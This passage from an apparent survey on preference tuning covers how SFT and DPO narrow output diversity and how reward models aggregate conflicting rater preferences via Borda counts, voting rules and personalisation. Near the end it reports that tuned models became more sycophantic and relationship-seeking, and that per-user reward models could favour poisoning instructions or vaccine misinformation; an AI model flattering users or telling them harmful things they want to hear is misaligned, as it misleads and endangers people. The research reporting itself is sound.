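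Evidence on how large the quality gap should be is mixed. *AIR* (2025) found that gaps of 2 or 3 points in an AI judge's ratings worked best, since smaller gaps were noisy and larger ones led to overfitting. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), models trained on pairs with gaps of at least 3 points scored 83.2 on one measure of instruction following, against 82.9 for gaps of 2 and 80.9 for gaps of 1. The smallest gaps did worst in both papers, perhaps partly because an AI judge can easily misorder two close responses.

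### How tuning narrows the next candidates

Many developers take their candidates from a model that has already been tuned. If tuning makes the model's responses more alike, the next raters have less variety to choose from. For example, if the chance of a religious reply falls from 4% to 1%, the share of four-candidate sets that contain one falls from 15% to 4%. Raters who want such a reply can seldom choose it, so the new data do little to train the model to write one, and the next round may make such replies even rarer. Rejected responses do not prevent this, because they come from the same narrow model.

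Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the first step of the loop in the 7B versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Version | Change from SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
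|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT can therefore narrow a model without any rejected responses. Karouzos and colleagues link the Think version's sharp loss of variety to its SFT data, which came from only two teacher models. The Instruct version's SFT data came from more sources, and it kept more variety until DPO. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built the Instruct version from the Think version after its SFT stage, so it had to regain variety that the model had already lost.

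In other experiments, preference tuning reduced diversity more than SFT did. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a much stronger effect from DPO than from SFT in earlier OLMo models. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B learned to summarise Reddit posts and was then tested on news articles. Its semantic diversity was 0.46 after SFT, 0.41 after KTO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. How much diversity each stage removes seems to depend on the data and on how much is left when the stage begins.

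Losing some variety is desirable, because wrong answers add variety too. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so removing errors had caused most of it. On IFEval, 83% remained. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of their variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

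The result on PRISM is more worrying for collecting preferences. The Think version lost 78% of its diversity on these prompts, where people have good reason to want different answers. The measure cannot show which viewpoints disappeared. Varied wording can hide the loss, since the models' vocabulary often became more diverse while their answers became more similar in meaning.

These experiments do not follow a model through several rounds of new human choices, so they cannot show how fast the loop runs. The news experiment hints at the effect of training on output like the model's own. Semantic diversity was only 0.07 after SFT on pseudo-labels (model-generated training targets), compared with 0.30 after ordinary SFT on the news data.

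### Keeping variety during training

One way to protect variety is to change the SFT loss. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports promising results with focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. At $\gamma = 2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.81. Training therefore does little to make likely tokens even likelier. DFT instead gives more weight to tokens that are already likely, so using it to improve accuracy may reduce variety.

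Preference tuning needs a different remedy, because its objective can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose raters prefer one of two good stories 60% of the time, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy writes the preferred story 98% of the time, because the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces this to the KL penalty, in which a single number controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the reference model. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own weight. Doubling the weight on variety from 0.1 to 0.2 would lower the preferred story's share to 88%. Raising the sampling temperature also adds variety, but it made the text less fluent at the settings the paper tested.

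Developers can instead choose pairs that reward variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the preferred response from the unusual good ones and the rejected response from the common poor ones. The developer decides how to measure variety and how much quality to give up for it, and the method increased both quality and variety on several creative-writing tasks. The measure determines which kind of variety is rewarded. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) ranks a list of differently worded answers with the same meaning above a repetitive list. This suits hallucination detection, but it would not add a religious reply to a set of secular ones.

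A developer who only needs varied candidates may not have to change the training. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an already tuned model, for diverse values, it could still produce many that it rarely expressed by default. This works only for views that the model has learned and can express well. Candidates can also come from human writing. *CommunityBench* (2026) uses Reddit comments that differ in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects any that are too similar to those already selected.

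## What can be learned when people disagree?

Even when candidate responses differ in ways that matter, people may want opposite things. Suppose half the raters pick response X over response Y 90% of the time, and the other half pick X only 10% of the time. When their choices are pooled, X wins 50% of comparisons (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). The result would be the same if every rater found X and Y equally good.

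Training gives the same result in both cases. If every pair contains one X and one Y, half the preferred responses are X, and SFT teaches the model to write each equally often. If the model draws both candidates itself and writes X 80% of the time, 80% of the winners are also X, so SFT doesn't change that rate. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives X and Y the same score, although every rater prefers one of them by a utility gap of about 2.2. DPO sets the gap in implicit reward to zero, which leaves the model at its reference probabilities.

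An uneven split is worse for the smaller group. If 60% of raters belong to the group that likes X, X wins 58% of comparisons. If X and Y start with equal probabilities, DPO's optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ is 96% for X and 4% for Y, so the other 40% of raters would rarely see the response they prefer.

### What anonymous choices determine

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out how much a developer can learn about a pair from choices with no record of who made them. Score a choice of X as +1, a choice of Y as −1 and no preference as 0. A rater's leaning is their average score if they could judge the pair many times. Three numbers then describe the raters:

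- $\mu$ is the average leaning.
- $\tau$ is the variance of the leanings between raters, which measures lasting disagreement.
- $\alpha$ is the share of judgments in which the rater has no preference.

X wins $(1+\mu)/2$ of the comparisons, so anonymous choices determine $\mu$. The theorem states that they determine neither of the other two, unless the raters are unanimous. Any values fit the data equally well if

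$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

If X wins 70% of the time, for example, $\mu$ is 0.4. But $\tau$ could be anywhere from 0, if every rater picks X 70% of the time, to 0.84, if 70% of raters always pick X and the rest always pick Y. Collecting more choices gives a more precise estimate of the 70% but does not narrow this range.

The theorem assumes that each rater has stable tendencies, and that a rater who has no preference but must choose is equally likely to pick either response. It does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, or even that utilities exist. The equal-probability assumption helps the developer, because if undecided raters tend to pick whichever response comes first, the developer can no longer recover even $\mu$ from the win rate.

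Two kinds of extra data fill the gap. Asking the same rater twice reveals $\tau$, and letting raters decline to choose reveals $\alpha$. Four very different groups of raters could produce a 50% win rate:

| Raters | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Decline if allowed | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have weak, changeable preferences | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Half always pick X, half always pick Y | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
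| Half pick X 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 18% | 0% | 0.64 |
| None has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

The first two percentages always differ by $\tau/2$, so the rate of agreement among the InstructGPT contractors is not enough on its own to determine how much of their disagreement would have lasted.

Repeating a question to the same rater works only if the second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's tendencies. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it, disagreement will look more lasting than it is. The method also needs many judgments of each pair. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary choices per pair and up to 64 judgments of each other kind. Most preference datasets have one choice per pair, so a developer would have to combine evidence from similar prompts, which the theorem does not cover.

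Asking raters to choose among three responses can help reveal differences in taste, even without repeated judgments from the same rater or rater names. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider two equal groups with opposite tastes. For example, suppose half the raters give A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 1 and 0. Every pair then splits 50–50. But if each rater picks a favourite of the three, A and C each get 38% of the choices and B gets 24%, whereas indifferent raters would give each a third. These choices identify the mix of tastes only if utility is a weighted sum of known features, the noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula extended to three options, and the candidates vary enough and do not depend on the rater's tastes.

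Response times may also be informative. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the population's average preference from anonymous choices and the time each one took, using the time as a sign of how strong the preference was.

### What one reward model computes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the other candidates.

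A reward model trained on comparisons from people who disagree can rank responses by Borda count, which is based on how often each response beats the alternatives. This order can differ from the order of average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it below other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two orders do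 match if hidden context, such as unrecorded differences between users, adds independent variation with the same distribution to the utility of every response.

The Borda count also limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences, which can be a safeguard. But it rewards dishonest voting. Someone who wants long answers could vote against medium ones, the main rival to long answers, even when they think the alternative is worse.

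Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO's implicit rewards follow the Borda count too, and that this can favour a response that nobody likes much. In their example, three equal groups of readers judge summaries of different lengths. The last two rows add the best policies at $\beta = 0.1$, starting from equal probabilities:

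| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to readers who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility to readers who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to readers who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| DPO's policy | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Best policy for average utility | 49% | 2% | 49% |

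The result also depends on which candidates the developer shows. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for the answers to 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda order, and for 136 it could change the winner.

Their remedy requires every type of rater to judge every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that all the types pick X, divided by the probability that they all pick Y, is $e$ raised to the sum of the types' utility gaps between X and Y. DPO on only the unanimous pairs, with its strength adjusted for the number of types, therefore recovers the average utilities. In the 90–10 case this would discard 82% of the pairs. They proved that with more than three types, every loss of this kind that leads to the right policy must ignore pairs on which the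 types disagree.

In a test on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater who preferred different response lengths, the remedy raised agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the test involved redrawing the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real raters. A cheaper version needs only two choices from the same person, but it corrects DPO only approximately.

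### A model for each person or group

A developer who records which person made each choice can avoid averaging people's preferences, but it is hard to get enough data from each person. For summaries of Reddit posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains personal reward models on 100 or 150 choices from each known rater and adapts them to new raters with up to 50.

The best test with real people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. The first had been trained with DPO on everyone's ratings. The second had also learned ten vectors for each person, which the software placed before the prompt. The third received a written description of the user in its prompt, and the fourth was the unchanged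 model.

| Version | Favourite first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unchanged model | Average first reply in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Unchanged | 22.0% | – | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

Pooled tuning gave three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and the personal vectors added about 1.5 points out of 100. Length explains part of both gains, since each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of winning the first choice by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the personal model kept a significant lead over the unchanged one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

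The small gain from personalization may reflect the training data as much as the people. PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person, and in the experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, its responses were too similar to teach models particular values.

People are also inconsistent. When participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment both rated and ranked the four conversations, the same conversation came top on both measures only 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o, role-playing each participant and reading the same conversations, picked the person's top-ranked one 40.1% of the time. This is a reason for some caution about studies of personalisation that use only simulated raters.

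Training a model for each group takes less data from each person than training a model for each individual, and a developer can look for groups without knowing who belongs to them. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a model. They estimate how well each copy explains each rater's choices, train each copy mainly on the raters it explains best, and repeat. They tested this on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each rater. Ordinary DPO correctly ranked 53% of the pairs for one of the opposed groups and 51% for the other, hardly better than chance. Models trained on the discovered groups scored 52% and 55% when raters chose between two responses, and 58% for both groups when they chose among three. Models trained with more data and the true groups known scored 76% and 77%.

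If the developer must release a single model, one proposal is to reduce the largest shortfall that any group suffers compared with its own best model. On simulated raters based on opinion polls in four countries, this cut the largest shortfall from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73.

Knowing who made each choice also lets a developer decide how much each person counts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF can reach any weighted average of individuals' preferences if the developer gives their choices suitable weights.

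### A distribution over utilities

A reward model can give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score, to reflect how differently people value it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train such a model on anonymous comparisons. For two responses X and Y, it predicts the chance that a score drawn from X's distribution exceeds one drawn from Y's. When people split 50–50 on a single pair, two distributions with equal averages fit perfectly whatever their spread, so the model has to infer the spread from comparisons with other responses and from the assumed shape of the distributions.

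Researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreak prompts. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% when it learned only from the harmlessness choices. The researchers also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Using a score near the bottom of that range reduced the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This works because a helpful but harmful answer has a wide range of scores, so the bottom of its range is low.

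The spread of opinion is much easier to learn when several people judge the same response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024; ICML 2025) used two datasets with multiple raters per item. Reward models that gave each response a single score gave similar rewards whether raters agreed or were divided, while models that predicted a distribution of scores could identify the divisive responses. A developer could send those responses to more raters or leave them out of training.

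### Choosing a voting rule

Since a reward model already acts as a voting rule, a developer might want to choose the rule deliberately. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two voters rank three responses R, G, B, and three voters rank them B, R, G. B wins under majority rule, beating each of the others by three votes to two. But R wins under the Borda count, with 7 points to B's 6 and G's 2, and RLHF likewise gave R a probability close to 1. Without G, which nobody ranks first, B would win under both majority rule and the Borda count.

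*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) offers the maximal lottery as an alternative, describing it as the outcome of a game. Two players each choose a probability distribution over responses, and the population votes between a response drawn from each. The maximal lottery is a distribution that no other can beat on average. In the simulation, it put nearly all its probability on B. If majorities form a cycle, with R beating G, G beating B and B beating R by equal margins, it gives each response a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the same kind of solution.

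Nash learning can use anonymous choices and does not need repeated choices from the same rater. These choices determine which response wins each comparison and by how much, but the raters must represent the people the model will serve. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility, and that RLHF's guarantee is worse. If the developer does not draw the compared responses independently, RLHF's worst-case loss in average utility has no limit.

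Majority rule still ignores how much people care. In the 60–40 example, the maximal lottery would always give X. The Pell Grant information would also lose, because most users vote against it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size.

### Offering several answers

A model can also present more than one view in its reply instead of picking one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this Overton pluralism, which is judged by whether the reply covers the views that people support or regard as defensible. The developer therefore needs a list of those views and people to judge them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two sources for such a list. OvertonBench uses people's judgments of whether a reply represents their view, and PluralEval extracts opinions from public discussions.

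Negatively correlated sampling can help a model cover more views, since it quadrupled the share of sets that included a traditional reply. But a list of views takes longer to read than one answer, and it does not help when the model has to act, for example by choosing which email to send.

### One standard or many

Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A person who asks how to poison a neighbour would prefer a reply that explains how, and a personal reward model would learn to score that reply highly. Someone who believes a false claim about a vaccine may prefer to hear it confirmed. Satisfying these preferences can harm the user or someone else.

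Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence that preferences are a poor guide here. On a ten-point scale, an AI grader scored the tuned models 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. People gave better ratings to replies with more of both, even after adjusting for length. Since this comparison includes the pooled model, it argues against relying on quick approval, from one person or from everyone, more than against personalisation.

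Advocates of pluralism reply that a shared standard also comes from somebody's preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that training on pooled choices follows the majority and can marginalise smaller groups, as in the Pell Grant example. Pluralism doesn't require a model to endorse every view, since a developer can limit the list of views to defensible ones, but people may then disagree about who decides what is defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the list vary between groups instead of assuming that everybody accepts the same one.

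The case for one standard is strongest where someone can check the answer, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or where a reply could injure a third party. It is much weaker for condolences, where some people want a religious reply and others a secular one. A single standard there would deny some people the reply they want without protecting anyone.

Comparisons alone cannot sort prompts into these kinds. Saravanan and colleagues point out that lasting disagreement may come from different values or from raters consistently reading the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some choices express no preference, so a developer should check whether there are preferences to aggregate before deciding how to aggregate them.
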